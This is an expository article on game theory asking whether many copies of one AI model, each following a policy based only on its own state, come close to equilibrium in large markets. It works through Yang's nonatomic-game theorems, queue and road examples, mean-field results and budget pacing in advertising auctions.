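# Do identical AI agents that ignore one another's states come close to equilibrium in large shared markets?

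## Games with many players, and policies that look only at one's own state

Thousands of copies of one AI model can trade in the same market at once, each for a different user. Suppose each copy sells one shop's remaining stock. It knows how much its own shop has left but not how much the others have, even though the price it can get depends on what all the other copies charge. Does each copy still do nearly as well for its user as it could?

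Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, had a partial answer well before such agents existed. When there are very many players and each is very small, a player can sometimes follow a rule based only on its own situation and lose almost nothing by ignoring everyone else's. Jian Yang, of Rutgers Business School, and others have proved versions of this result. But their players are abstract, and the proofs don't show that copies of a deployed model will behave like them. One reason for caution, from Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari's *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), is that agents built from the same model may interpret a shared message alike, which links otherwise separate decisions. They expect this to matter wherever users compete for limited capacity, on roads, in computing services or in electricity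 supply.

### States, policies and equilibrium

*Analysis of Markovian Competitive Situations using Nonatomic Games* (Yang, 2015) describes a pricing game that illustrates most of the terms used here. Many firms start a selling season with stocks of the same product, and each wants to earn as much as it can before the season ends. A firm's *state* describes its situation at a given time, here the number of units it has left. Its *action* is the price it charges. Demand is random and depends on the firm's own price and its rivals' prices, and the firm carries any unsold units into the next period. Each firm knows its own inventory but not the others'.

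A *state-to-action policy* is a rule that picks an action from the agent's own state and ignores the states of others. The rule may change from one period to the next, and it may be random. For example, a firm's policy might include charging 12 dollars when it has forty units left in week three. The *aggregate* is the distribution of states and actions across the whole population. In this example, it gives the share of firms at each combination of stock and price. Rivals affect a firm only through this distribution, so it doesn't matter which rival charges which price.

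Ezaki and colleagues use a simpler game, in which states hardly matter. Drivers choose at the same moment between two identical roads, and travel time on a road is

20 + 80 × (share of drivers on that road) minutes.

An even split gives everyone a trip of 60 minutes, and no driver can shorten theirs by switching roads alone. With 50 drivers, one who switched would be the 26th on the other road and would take 61.6 minutes. The even split is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by *unilateral deviation*, in which one agent changes its policy while all others keep theirs. Agents might still gain by changing their policies together. For example, firms in a pricing equilibrium might all earn more if they agreed to charge more.

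In an *ε-equilibrium*, no agent can gain more than a small amount ε by changing only its own strategy. *The equilibrium properties of direct strategy profiles in games with many players* (Chen, Wu and Xu, 2025) gives an example simple enough to work out ε by hand. Drivers choose between a wide road, where the travel time equals the share of drivers who use it, and a narrow road, where it equals twice that share. If the drivers formed a continuous stream, so that a single car had no effect on travel times, the two times would be equal with two thirds of the stream on the wide road and one third on the narrow one, and every trip would take 2/3 of a time unit.

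Now suppose a finite number of drivers, *n*, each pick a road at random, with probability 1/3 for the narrow road and 2/3 for the wide. The expected time is (2*n* + 4)/(3*n*) on the narrow road and (2*n* + 1)/(3*n*) on the wide. The times differ because a driver's own car adds to the congestion, twice as much on the narrow road as on the wide. A driver who always took the wide road while the others kept randomizing would save 1/(3*n*) on average. With 100 drivers, that is about half a percent of the travel time.

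The policy has to be random because the drivers are all alike, and a deterministic policy would send them all down the same road. The equilibrium determines what share of drivers takes each road, but both roads are equally good for any single driver, so self-interest does not determine who takes which. If each driver independently picks a road at random, using those shares as probabilities, the actual shares come out approximately right without coordination.

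Authors differ somewhat on which players must gain no more than ε by deviating. Chen and colleagues allow a share of the players, no larger than ε, to gain more. Yang averages performance over the states an agent may be in, so an agent in a rare state could do noticeably better by deviating.

### Negligible players and a predictable aggregate

Exact equilibria of large dynamic games are mostly infeasible to compute. Under the standard concept, Markov perfect equilibrium, an agent's strategy depends on the current state of every player. A firm facing fifty rivals with ten possible stock levels each would have to account for 10<sup>50</sup> combinations of rivals' levels, or about 12.6 billion if it only counts how many rivals are at each level. A policy that depends only on the firm's own stock level needs ten entries per period. Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub (2010), in *Equilibria of Dynamic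 Games with Many Players*, object to the standard concept both because it is hard to compute and because, as the number of players grows, it becomes implausible that any of them tracks the others so closely.

A policy that looks only at one's own state is defensible under an idealization. In a *nonatomic game*, the players form a continuum, like the points on a line, and none of them can affect the aggregate alone. Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, argued for modelling markets this way. Economists had long assumed that one trader's influence is negligible under perfect competition, but with finitely many traders it is never exactly zero. In a continuum, the total is an integral, and changing the integrand at a single point does not change the integral. An atom is a point with positive weight of its own. Aumann gave General Motors as an example of a market participant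 that does not fit the continuum model.

He also thought the idea was less outlandish than it sounds. Physicists treat a fluid as continuous, although they know it consists of finitely many molecules, because otherwise they would have to solve the equations of motion for each one.

Even when each player is negligible, the crowd's behavior is predictable only if chance affects the players independently. If each of *n* agents takes a given road with probability one half, independently of the others, the share on that road has a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*), which is 5 percentage points for 100 agents and half a point for 10,000. This is the law of large numbers, and in the continuum the spread is zero. Randomness that affects each agent independently of the others is an *individual shock*. A *common shock* affects many agents at once, and adding agents does not average it out. If a single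 coin toss decided the road for every agent, the share on either road would be zero or one, whether there were ten agents or 10,000.

In each period of Yang's model, every agent draws two shocks of its own. An agent in state *s* first draws a shock *g*, which it uses to randomize its action, and takes the action *x*(*s*, *g*). All agents' states and actions form the aggregate *μ*, and the agent's payoff depends on its state, its action and *μ*. The agent then draws a second shock *i*, such as random variation in that week's demand, and its state, its action, *μ* and *i* determine its next state.

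Anyone who knows the initial distribution of states and the policy that all agents follow can compute *μ* for the first period, use it to compute the distribution of states at the start of the second, and so on to the end. With a continuum of agents, this calculation involves no randomness, so a firm can predict the distribution of stocks across firms even though it cannot predict its own stock.

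### The forecast behind the policy

This is why an agent can leave the others' states out of its policy. A firm that saw its rivals' stock would learn only what it could have computed before the season began. Yang calls such policies "observation-blind", and in his results they work whether agents can see everything about the others or nothing.

A "blind" policy maps a player's own state to an action and ignores the *current* states of others, but whoever chooses it does so as a best response to a forecast of the aggregate. Suppose a firm has forty units left in the last week. It should charge a lot if most of its rivals have sold out by then and much less if their warehouses are still full, though its own state is the same in both cases. The equilibrium policy contains the right price for that week because it is calculated from a forecast of how much stock the rivals will hold. A firm that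 charged whatever seemed sensible for forty units, without such a forecast, would also be following a state-to-action policy, but the theorems would not cover it.

The agents' forecast of the aggregate must also be correct. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, describe a calculation in two steps. The first takes the path of the aggregate as given, as if no single choice could alter it, and finds the best policy for one agent. The second computes the aggregate that results when the whole population follows that policy. If the result matches the path assumed at the start, the policy is an equilibrium of the idealized game.

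Many plausible forecasts turn out to be wrong once every firm acts on them. Suppose every firm expects its rivals to sell out early, so it holds back stock to sell at high prices at the end of the season. Because all the firms hold back stock, none sells out early and the high prices never come. Each firm responded sensibly to its forecast, but the forecast was wrong. Identical agents with identical policies are therefore not automatically in equilibrium, however many there are.

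### From a continuum of traders to mean-field games

Aumann's paper was about the exchange of goods. Schmeidler (1973), in *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, extended John Nash's theorem on the existence of equilibria to games with a continuum of players. He also showed that, under a restriction on the payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. Players in his games move only once, so their actions can't affect their own situation later.

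Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Rosenthal added time and individual states in 1988, in what they called anonymous sequential games. They proved that an equilibrium exists when the aggregate evolves without randomness, and Bergin and Bernhardt (1989) extended the proof to games with uncertainty about the aggregate. *A Link between Sequential Semi-anonymous Nonatomic Games and their Large Finite Counterparts* (Yang, 2015) also starts from Jovanovic and Rosenthal's game.

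Hopenhayn (1992), in *Entry, Exit, and firm Dynamics in Long Run Equilibrium*, applied the same idea to an industry. In the data he cites, more than forty percent of manufacturing firms disappeared over five-year periods, and he wanted a model in which such turnover could coexist with a steady industry. The only uncertainty in his model is each firm's productivity, which fluctuates independently of the others'. A firm leaves when its productivity falls below a threshold, and new firms pay a cost to enter. Because there are no industry-wide shocks, firms can foresee the paths of industry prices, output and employment, and each needs to track only its own productivity.

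Hopenhayn concentrated on what he called stationary equilibrium, where the aggregate stays constant because entry, exit, growth and decline offset one another. This convenient assumption does not fit every market. Yang points out that stocks in his pricing game can only fall, so a policy fitted to a long-run average would be wrong, and the forecast has to follow the aggregate period by period.

Mathematicians and engineers arrived at much the same structure in the 2000s, for games in continuous time. Huang and colleagues came to it from control engineering. Lasry and Lions (2007), in *Mean field games*, took the name from physics, where a mean-field model replaces the effects of many particles on one another with their average effect. *Mean-field game* is now the usual term in mathematics and machine learning for dynamic games of this kind. Cardaliaguet (2021), in *A short course on Mean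 field games*, explains the theory's appeal by remarking that it is unrealistic for a player to collect detailed information on the states of all the others, and that fortunately this information is also useless.

### What has to hold for copies of one model

Much of this work concerns the idealized game, in which, by construction, no single agent affects the outcome. A *fleet* (many running copies of one AI model, serving either one operator or many users) is finite and operates in a real market. The theory requires four premises to show that a fleet's members come close to equilibrium while ignoring one another's states.

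- The policy that the copies share is an equilibrium of the nonatomic game. Deploying one model everywhere gives all the copies the same policy, which is a different matter from giving them a best response to the aggregate they jointly produce.
- The agents act independently of one another, apart from what their states and the aggregate account for. Adlakha and colleagues rule out common shocks by assumption and call the assumption important for their results. Copies of one model have the same weights and may receive the same messages, so this premise needs evidence.
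- The population is large enough, and payoffs change smoothly with the aggregate. In a finite population the forecast is always slightly off, and that is harmless only where a slightly different aggregate means a slightly different payoff.
- Nobody is dominant. A *dominant participant* is an agent or operator large enough to move the aggregate alone, and smaller agents cannot rationally ignore the state of such a competitor. Ten thousand copies that take orders from one company may be a single participant of this sort.

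## The theorem: why ignoring others can cost little in a large population

Yang proves that if a policy is an equilibrium of the nonatomic game, then in a large enough finite population no agent can gain much by abandoning it alone. This is because when many agents follow the same policy, good or bad, the aggregate stays close to a forecast that anyone could have computed in advance. If the policy is also a best response to that forecast, it is nearly a best response to the actual aggregate.

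### The model and its continuity conditions

An agent's payoff is *ψ*(*s*, *x*, *μ*) and its next state is *θ*(*s*, *x*, *μ*, *i*). Its action *x* comes from the policy *x*(*s*, *g*), where *g* is its shock before acting and *i* is its shock after. All agents share these three functions, which may change between periods. The shocks are independent across agents and periods, and payoffs are bounded.

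The aggregate *μ* is a joint distribution of stocks and prices, so it shows things that separate lists of each would not, for example whether the firms with full warehouses also have low prices. Yang includes actions in *μ* because rivals' prices affect a firm's demand, and therefore its revenue this week and its stock next week.

In a population of *n* agents, each agent faces the distribution formed by the other *n* − 1, so the aggregate differs slightly from agent to agent. This complicates the proofs but has little effect, because adding or removing one agent changes any group's share of the population by at most 1/*n*.

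The theorems also need small errors in the forecast to have small effects. Yang measures the difference between two distributions with the Prohorov metric. Roughly, two populations are within ε of each other if one could pair up their members so that all but a fraction ε of the pairs differ by at most ε. He then assumes that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 for which four conditions hold:

- S1, on transitions: two agents with nearly the same state and action, who face the same aggregate and draw the same shock, almost always move to nearly the same state. In symbols, if (*s*, *x*) and (*s*′, *x*′) are within δ of each other, then *θ*(*s*, *x*, *μ*, *i*) and *θ*(*s*′, *x*′, *μ*, *i*) are within ε with probability greater than 1 − ε.
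- S2, on transitions: a small change in the aggregate almost always makes little difference to where an agent moves. If *μ* and *μ*′ are within δ, then *θ*(*s*, *x*, *μ*, *i*) and *θ*(*s*, *x*, *μ*′, *i*) are within ε with probability greater than 1 − ε, for every *s* and *x*.
- F1, on payoffs: agents with nearly the same state and action earn nearly the same. If (*s*, *x*) and (*s*′, *x*′) are within δ, then |*ψ*(*s*, *x*, *μ*) − *ψ*(*s*′, *x*′, *μ*)| < ε.
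- F2, on payoffs: a small change in the aggregate changes payoffs only slightly. If *μ* and *μ*′ are within δ, then |*ψ*(*s*, *x*, *μ*) − *ψ*(*s*, *x*, *μ*′)| < ε, for every *s* and *x*.

In S2 and F2, the same δ has to work for every state and action. Otherwise, however small the forecast error became, some agents might still react strongly to it.

The policy must also be continuous, meaning that agents in nearly the same state who draw the same *g* should almost always take nearly the same action. A referee found critical errors in the original definition of this condition and in two of the proofs, and Yang corrected them in the published version. Originally, the set of shocks that led to similar outcomes could differ between pairs of states. The corrected proofs require a single set of likely shocks that works for all states.

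The correction matters most when states are continuous and actions are discrete. Suppose a firm cuts its price if a random number between 0 and 1 is below the fraction of its stock that remains. Two firms with nearly equal stocks almost always act alike when given the same random number, because it rarely falls between their fractions. But any random number falls between the fractions of *some* pair of nearly equal firms, so no single set of shocks makes the firms in every such pair act alike. This natural policy therefore meets the original condition but fails the corrected one. With finitely many states, a suitable set of shocks always exists.

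### The aggregate is predictable under any shared policy

Suppose *n* agents draw their initial states independently from a distribution *σ*<sub>1</sub>, and all follow the same continuous policy. The nonatomic game with the same start and policy gives a forecast *σ*<sub>1</sub>, *σ*<sub>2</sub>, *σ*<sub>3</sub>, … of the distribution of states in each period. By Theorem 1, for any ε > 0, if *n* is large enough, then with probability greater than 1 − ε the actual distribution stays within ε of the forecast in every period of the game.

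In a queueing example, half the agents in a population have a job waiting for a shared computing service. In each period, a waiting agent requests service with probability 0.6. The service has capacity for 20 percent of the population, and if more agents than that make a request, every request has the same chance of success. An agent without a job gets a new one with probability 0.2. An agent's state is "waiting" or "idle". The shock *g* determines whether a waiting agent makes a request. The shock *i* determines whether the request succeeds or, for an idle agent, whether a new job arrives.

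With a continuum of agents, the first three periods go as follows (all numbers are shares of the population):

| Period | Waiting at the start | Make a request | Finish their job | Get a new job | Waiting at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.192 | 0.192 | 0.136 | 0.264 |

The service runs at capacity in the first two periods and can handle every request by the third. If the game continued, the share of agents waiting would settle at 0.25, where 15 percent of the agents finish a job each period and another 15 percent get one.

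In a finite population these shares are only approximate. Suppose that exactly 50 of 100 agents start with a job and that the service completes exactly 20 jobs. Only the number of new jobs is then random. Each of the 50 idle agents gets one with probability 0.2, so the number of new jobs has a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 2.8. After one period, the share of agents waiting therefore averages 40 percent, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points. With 10,000 agents in the same proportions, the standard deviation is about 0.28 points.

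A service that always completes exactly 20 jobs doesn't quite fit Yang's model, because one agent's success makes another's less likely. In the model, each request succeeds or fails independently, with probability 2/3 if 30 of 100 agents make a request. The number of completed jobs then varies as well, which raises the error to 3.8 points with 100 agents and 0.38 with 10,000. In Theorem 1, the agents also draw their initial states at random, which raises the error to about 5.5 points with 100 agents and 0.55 with 10,000.

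Yang proves the theorem one period at a time. He first assumes that agents respond to the forecast aggregate instead of the actual one. Each agent's next state then depends only on its own state and its own shocks, so the law of large numbers applies, and the population ends the period close to the forecast. He then puts the actual aggregate back in. Because the actual aggregate is close to the forecast, S2 ensures that few agents end up in a very different state.

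Suppose 33 of 100 agents make a request in the first period instead of the expected 30. Each request then has a 20/33 chance of success, or about 61 percent, rather than 67 percent. This changes the outcome for about two of the 33.

The distribution at the end of one period is the starting point for the next, so Yang can repeat the argument until the game ends. In the queue, errors shrink from one period to the next. An error of one point in the share waiting falls to 0.8 points after a period when the service is at capacity, and to 0.2 points after a period when it is not. In a game where errors doubled every period, an error of 0.28 points would grow to about 9 points after five periods. Theorem 1 holds for such games too, since the length of the game stays fixed while *n* grows, but a longer game may need many more agents to keep the error small.

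Theorem 1 does not involve payoffs, so it holds whether or not the shared policy serves anyone's interests. Ten thousand copies of one AI model that shared a policy and drew independent shocks would be predictable as a group even if the policy was bad for each of them.

### An equilibrium policy stays nearly optimal

Theorem 2 is about payoffs, and it requires the shared policy to be an equilibrium of the nonatomic game. Call this policy *x*\*. Let *V*<sub>n</sub>(*y*) be the total payoff that an agent can expect, from some period onward, if it follows another rule *y* in that period and *x*\* afterwards, while all the others follow *x*\* throughout. Given S1, S2, F1, F2 and a continuous *x*\*, for any ε > 0 and large enough *n*,

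*V*<sub>n</sub>(*x*\*) ≥ *V*<sub>n</sub>(*y*) − ε

in every period and for every rule *y* that uses only the agent's own state and shock. Agents that can see the aggregate have more ways to deviate, and the inequality does not mention them.

The proof compares the finite game with the nonatomic one. If *V*(*y*) is the payoff from the same deviation in the nonatomic game, then

*V*<sub>n</sub>(*y*) ≈ *V*(*y*) ≤ *V*(*x*\*) ≈ *V*<sub>n</sub>(*x*\*).

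The middle inequality is the definition of an equilibrium. Yang proves the two approximations by working backward from the last period, where only the current payoff matters. By Theorem 1 the aggregate is probably close to the forecast, and by F2 the payoff is then close to its value in the nonatomic game. In each earlier period, the agent's total payoff also depends on the state it will move into, whose value the previous step of the proof has already established. The aggregate will occasionally be far from the forecast, but because payoffs are bounded, these rare cases have little effect on the average payoff.

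In a finite population, a deviation also changes the aggregate slightly, and the other agents may respond in later periods. But one agent changes the aggregate by at most 1/*n*, and the argument for Theorem 1 shows that such a small disturbance stays small over the rest of the game. The approximations also have to be equally good for every rule *y*. Otherwise, for each population size, there might be some deviation that still gained the agent a lot.

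The queue shows why the equilibrium requirement matters. Suppose the game lasts one period, a completed job is worth 1 to its agent, and requests are free. When everyone requests service with probability 0.6, a request succeeds with probability 2/3, so an agent with a waiting job gets it done with probability 0.4. A single agent that always requested service would raise its probability to 2/3, and its gain would be the same among 10,000 agents as among 100. The policy is therefore not an equilibrium, even though Theorem 1 predicts the aggregate it produces almost perfectly.

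If all the waiting agents always made a request, half the population would compete for the same capacity, and each request would succeed with probability 0.4. The agents would get their jobs done exactly as often as before, but now no agent could do better by changing how often it asked.

Now suppose that a request costs two thirds of the value of a completed job. If everyone follows the 0.6 policy, the expected benefit of a request equals its cost, so agents are indifferent to making one and the policy is an equilibrium of the nonatomic game. In a finite population it is only approximately an equilibrium, because the number of requests fluctuates. A drop in requests raises an agent's chance of success more than an equal rise lowers it, so the average chance is slightly above two thirds (about 68.2 percent with 100 agents). An agent with a waiting job could therefore gain by always making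 a request. The gain would be about 0.6 percent of a job's value with 100 agents and 0.006 percent with 10,000.

These examples use the same 0.6 policy and differ only in the cost of a request. Whether a fleet's shared policy is an equilibrium therefore depends on what its users gain and lose, and can't be determined from data on the fleet's behavior alone.

### Deviations that last for many periods

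Theorem 2 limits an agent's average gain over its own state as well as the states of the others. In the queue with costly requests and 100 agents, agents with a job gain 0.6 percent of a job's value on average, but half the agents have no job and nothing to gain, so the overall average is 0.3 percent.

Theorem 2 also covers only deviations that last a single period. This doesn't matter for an exact equilibrium that holds in every state of a game of fixed length, since an agent that can never gain by changing its action once can't gain from a longer plan either. The reasoning is weaker for an average over states, because a firm might deviate once to reach an unusual state, for instance by holding back far more stock than its rivals, and then deviate again from there. Few agents who follow the policy ever reach such states, so the average gives them almost no weight.

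In the earlier paper, where states and actions are discrete, Yang proves a version without this gap. Whatever state an agent is in, it can't gain more than ε, averaged only over the others' states, by switching to any other sequence of state-to-action rules for the rest of the game. "Discrete" means that there is a minimum distance between any two states, as with stocks in whole units or prices in whole cents. This minimum distance makes conditions like S1 and F1 unnecessary, and the policy doesn't need to be continuous. The result still requires the counterparts of S2 and F2, which are that transitions and payoffs must not react sharply to a small change in the aggregate.

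For the discrete version, Yang groups the agents by state. As the population grows, every state that holds a positive share of it contains more and more agents, so the law of large numbers applies to the actions within each state. He then groups the agents by both state and action and applies the law to their next states.

After the first period, the agents' states depend on one another because everyone has reacted to the same chance fluctuations in the aggregate. The proof allows for this dependence. It requires only that the new randomness in each period be independent and that the distribution of the whole population be close to the forecast with high probability.

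An agent might use these links to treat its own state as evidence about the others. For instance, a failed request may mean that more agents than expected made one. Yang shows that, at least with finitely many states, even an agent that draws the best possible inference gains little in a large population, because its revised estimate of the aggregate is almost the same as the original forecast. This result depends on the agents being interchangeable. If one agent were a special case, the population could match the forecast while that agent's own state followed a quite different distribution.

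The discrete version is more reassuring because a user looking for a better policy for one copy of a model will probably try it for more than one period. Real systems also mostly record stocks, budgets and jobs in discrete units.

### Games without a fixed end

Many markets have no last period. For these, Yang assumes that the payoff and transition functions never change and that agents discount payoffs by a factor *α* < 1 per period. Like Hopenhayn, he considers stationary equilibria. Such an equilibrium consists of a policy *x*\* and a distribution of states *σ*\*. When every agent follows *x*\*, the distribution stays at *σ*\*, and no agent can do better than *x*\* while it stays there.

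The queue has such an equilibrium if requests are free and a completed job is worth something to its agent. Every waiting agent makes a request, and one sixth of the population is waiting at the start of each period. This is less than the capacity of 20 percent, so all of them finish. A fifth of the other five sixths get a new job, so one sixth of the population is waiting again at the start of the next period. The 0.6 policy also has a distribution that stays the same each period, with a quarter of the agents waiting. But every request then succeeds, so an agent that holds back a request only delays its own payoff, and the policy is not an equilibrium.

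Theorem 3 is the counterpart of Theorem 2 for such games. If the agents draw their initial states from *σ*\* and *n* is large enough, then an agent that follows *x*\* forever gets, on average, a payoff at most ε lower than it could get by deviating in the first period.

The idea of the proof is to cut the game short. The distant future counts for so little that one can ignore everything after some period *t* and apply the argument for Theorem 2 to what is left. If no single payoff exceeds *K* in size, it is enough to choose

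*t* ≥ ln(6*K*/(ε(1 − *α*)))/ln(1/*α*) + 1.

For *K* = 1 and ε = 0.05, this gives 153 periods when *α* is 0.95 and 936 periods when *α* is 0.99. The finite game has to stay close to its forecast for more periods when agents are more patient. An automated trader that acts every second and hardly discounts from one second to the next is very patient, so the result may require a very large population.

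### Where the guarantee stops

All three theorems concern populations at or near the forecast distribution. Suppose that, in the one-period queue with costly requests, an outage leaves every agent with a waiting job instead of half of them. If the agents keep following the 0.6 policy, 60 percent of the population makes a request and only a third of the requests succeed. Each request then costs two thirds of a job's value but returns only one third on average. An agent would gain 20 percent of a job's value by making no request, compared with 0.6 percent in the normal case with 100 agents.

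A larger population does not help here. Ten thousand agents would follow the new path as predictably as the old one, but they chose their policy for a different starting point. In the longer version of the queue, the share waiting would be 1.00, 0.80, 0.64 and then 0.512, roughly twice the forecast at every step. The theorems would apply again if the agents switched to an equilibrium policy for the new starting point, but to do that they would have to learn that the outage had happened.

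The theorems also don't give the number of agents needed. They hold for "large enough" *n*, and Yang leaves the rate of convergence to future research, although he mentions computations in a related pricing problem as a sign that populations "in the tens" might be enough. The errors calculated for the queue depend on its particular numbers and do not carry over to other games.

Theorems 2 and 3 start from a given equilibrium and do not show that one exists or that it meets the continuity condition. In the discrete paper, Yang cites Jovanovic and Rosenthal's existence proof for games with compact state and action spaces and continuous payoffs and transitions. Their proof gives an equilibrium distribution of states and actions, which determines a policy for every state that some share of the population occupies. The policy need not be optimal in states that nobody occupies.

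### Parallel results for mean-field games

Researchers on mean-field games have proved similar theorems under somewhat different assumptions. In *Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost*, Saldi, Başar and Raginsky (2016) study discrete-time games in which agents minimize discounted costs over an infinite horizon. They prove that the game with infinitely many agents has an equilibrium. They also show that if every agent in a large finite population follows the equilibrium policy, none can reduce its cost by more than ε by switching to another state-to-action policy, even if it switches for the whole game. In the infinite population, the equilibrium policy is optimal even among policies that use an agent's full history and the current distribution of states.

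In Saldi and colleagues' model, agents affect one another only through the distribution of *states*, whereas Yang's *μ* also contains actions. In a queue under their model, the chance of success would depend on how many agents had a job waiting, not on how many made a request. To fit the pricing game into their model, the firms' states would have to include last week's prices, and rivals' prices would then affect demand only after a delay.

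So far, each agent has known its own state exactly. In practice, an AI agent may have to infer its user's stock from an incomplete sales log. Saldi, Başar and Raginsky (2017) extend the result in *Approximate Nash Equilibria in Partially Observed Stochastic Games with Mean-Field Interactions* to agents that see only noisy signals of their own states. An agent's policy has to use all the signals it has received, since an old signal may help the agent interpret a new one. The proof treats the true state and all past signals as one larger state. The policy depends only on the part of this larger state that the agent can see, and much of the earlier argument still applies.

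The approximation again requires that costs and transitions change only slightly when the aggregate changes slightly. The quality of an agent's signals must not depend on the aggregate, and the policy must be continuous and deterministic. This last condition would exclude the 0.6 policy in the queue. It is easier to meet when every situation has a single best action, which Saldi and colleagues derive from conditions that include strictly convex costs. A market where many agents face the same choice between two equally good options, such as two identical roads, has no single best action.

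They also compare the policy only with alternatives that use only an agent's own signals. They argue that agents usually have access to nothing else, and that collecting everyone's observations would be intractable in a large system. This is plausible for drivers or small shops, but less so for copies of a model on a platform that publishes prices and queue lengths to all of them.

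## Two markets where the approximation has been tested: advertising auctions and dynamic pricing

When someone opens a web page, an auction often decides which advertisement they see. An advertiser may enter thousands or millions of these auctions during one campaign, with a single budget for all of them. *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets* (Afiouni and Kroer, 2026) explains that advertisers tell the platform what a click is worth to them, how much they can spend and whom they want to reach, and the platform's software bids for each of them. The market therefore has many automated bidders, each with its own budget and each adjusting to its own spending. Sellers who set prices according to their remaining stock form a second market of this kind, and researchers have worked out large-population results for both.

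### How a bidder paces its budget

Suppose a click is worth 2 dollars to an advertiser, and the platform predicts a 1 percent chance that a particular visitor will click. Showing the ad to that visitor, called an impression, is then worth 2 cents. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. An advertiser with plenty of money should bid 2 cents, because its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. If an advertiser with a small budget also bid full value for every impression, it could run out of money by noon and miss better impressions in the afternoon.

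*Pacing* avoids this by multiplying all of an advertiser's values by the same number *α*, between 0 and 1. With *α* = 0.6, the advertiser bids 1.2 cents for the impression above. It wins an impression if the highest rival bid is below 0.6 times the impression's value, so it buys only the best bargains, those that bring at least 1.67 cents of value for every cent it pays. As long as rivals' bids stay the same, a more complicated rule can't do better, except in how it handles ties.

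The right *α* depends on the rivals' bids, which the advertiser doesn't know in advance, so the software finds it by trial and error. In one version that Afiouni and Kroer analyze, it makes this update after each auction:

log *α*<sub>new</sub> = log *α*<sub>old</sub> − *η* × (payment − target)

The target is the budget divided by the number of auctions, *η* is a small step size, and *α* never goes above 1. If the target is 0.2 cents, *η* is 0.05 with payments in cents, and the advertiser wins at a price of 0.9 cents, *α* falls from 0.6 to 0.579. If the advertiser loses, it pays nothing and *α* rises from 0.6 to 0.606. At that price, the rises and falls cancel out when it wins two auctions in nine, so its average spending matches the target of 0.2 cents per auction.

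This is a state-to-action policy in which the state is *α* and the value of the current impression, and the action is the bid. The aggregate is the distribution of everyone's bids. Unlike a firm in Yang's pricing game, the bidder doesn't need to forecast the aggregate, because *α* already reflects what rivals' bids have cost it so far. This works only if rivals bid in the next auctions much as they did in the last ones.

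### Results for large auction markets

Iyer, Johari and Sundararajan (2011), in *Mean Field Equilibria of Dynamic Auctions with Learning*, studied bidders who have no budget limit and don't know what a click is worth to them, but learn a little more each time they win. Each bidder treats the distribution of rival bids as fixed at its long-run average and tracks only its own belief about the value of a click. Its best strategy is to bid the expected value of the click plus the expected future benefit of what it would learn by winning. If it expects a click to be worth $1.00 and the information from that click to add 10 cents in later auctions, it should bid $1.10.

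Iyer and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists. They also prove that when all the other bidders follow it, a bidder's loss from following it too goes to zero as the number of bidders grows. As evidence that real bidders think this way, they point to Google's bid simulator, which showed advertisers a summary of past bids rather than a record of what each competitor did. In their numerical work, they study the auctioneer's revenue but don't measure how much a bidder loses in a market of a given size. They find that the benefit of setting a minimum price could be 15 to 30 percent higher if the auctioneer allowed for the bidders' learning.

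Balseiro, Besbes and Weintraub (2015) added budgets in *Repeated Auctions with Budgets in Ad Exchanges*. In their "fluid mean-field equilibrium", a bidder treats rival bids as draws from a fixed distribution, and its spending has to match its budget only on average. The optimal bid is then the bidder's value times a constant *α*, as in pacing, and *α* depends on how much one more cent of budget would be worth. If *α* = 0.6, an extra cent buys 1.67 cents of value. They show that this equilibrium approximates rational bidding well in large markets.

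In both of these models the bidder knows the distribution it faces. *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets* (Balseiro and Gur, 2019) drops this requirement. Its bidders know neither the distribution of their own values nor anything about their competitors, and they adjust their bids according to what they have spent. The paper proves that this strategy does as well as possible in the long run against rival bids drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The strategy also gives the best guarantee available against arbitrary bids.

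When all bidders use such a rule, their multipliers converge, and if there are enough auctions and competitors, a bidder would gain almost nothing by switching to any other strategy, even with complete information about the market. For auctions, this later result is much stronger than Yang's Theorem 2, which covers only deviations that last one period and use the agent's own state.

Bidders come close to equilibrium only when there are many auctions and many competitors. Each bidder needs many auctions to find its multiplier. Having many competitors removes one reason to bid strategically. A bidder might otherwise push up a rival's payments so that the rival runs out of money and bids less later, but this is hardly worthwhile if the two meet in one auction in a thousand.

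The proof that the multipliers converge also needs a condition on spending that Afiouni and Kroer describe as strong. Roughly, when several multipliers change at once, spending as a whole has to move in the same direction as the multipliers. In 2007, Borgs and colleagues found numerical evidence that a similar rule converges in second-price auctions, but they could prove it only for first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids.

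### When the bidders settle down

Without some such condition, pacing in second-price auctions may have several equilibria, and bidders who keep responding optimally to one another can cycle without reaching any of them. Finding even an approximate equilibrium is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game, and Chen and Li proved in 2025 that it stays hard when the approximation may be off by a constant factor.

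Afiouni and Kroer attribute the problem to bidders who win by a wide margin. Suppose an advertiser bids 2 cents on every impression and the next-highest bid is always 0.5 cents. If rivals raise their bids to 0.6 cents, the advertiser wins the same impressions and pays 20 percent more. Lowering its own bid to 1.5 cents or 1 cent saves nothing, because its spending doesn't change until its bid gets down to 0.6 cents, when it loses every impression at once. When competition is close, the advertiser also loses some impressions as rivals raise their bids, which offsets the higher prices, and a small cut in its own bid saves money immediately.

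They prove that if each bidder's spending reacts more strongly to its own multiplier than to all its rivals' multipliers together, the equilibrium is unique, and the update rule above converges to it when the steps shrink over time at a suitable rate. They also study a model in which values vary randomly and independently between impressions. With a moderate amount of variation, the condition on spending holds if no bidder could win more than 86.6 percent of any type of impression, whatever the multipliers.

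A bidder with enough comparable rivals can't win that large a share. The number required depends on how low the rivals might bid. For each type of impression, 16 rivals would be enough if pacing could reduce each rival's average bid to a tenth of the bidder's own unpaced average, but the formula requires about 1,550 if pacing could reduce it to a hundredth. A platform with 10,000 advertisers may still fall short if only two of them want to reach retired dentists. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so pacing may also converge in markets that fail them.

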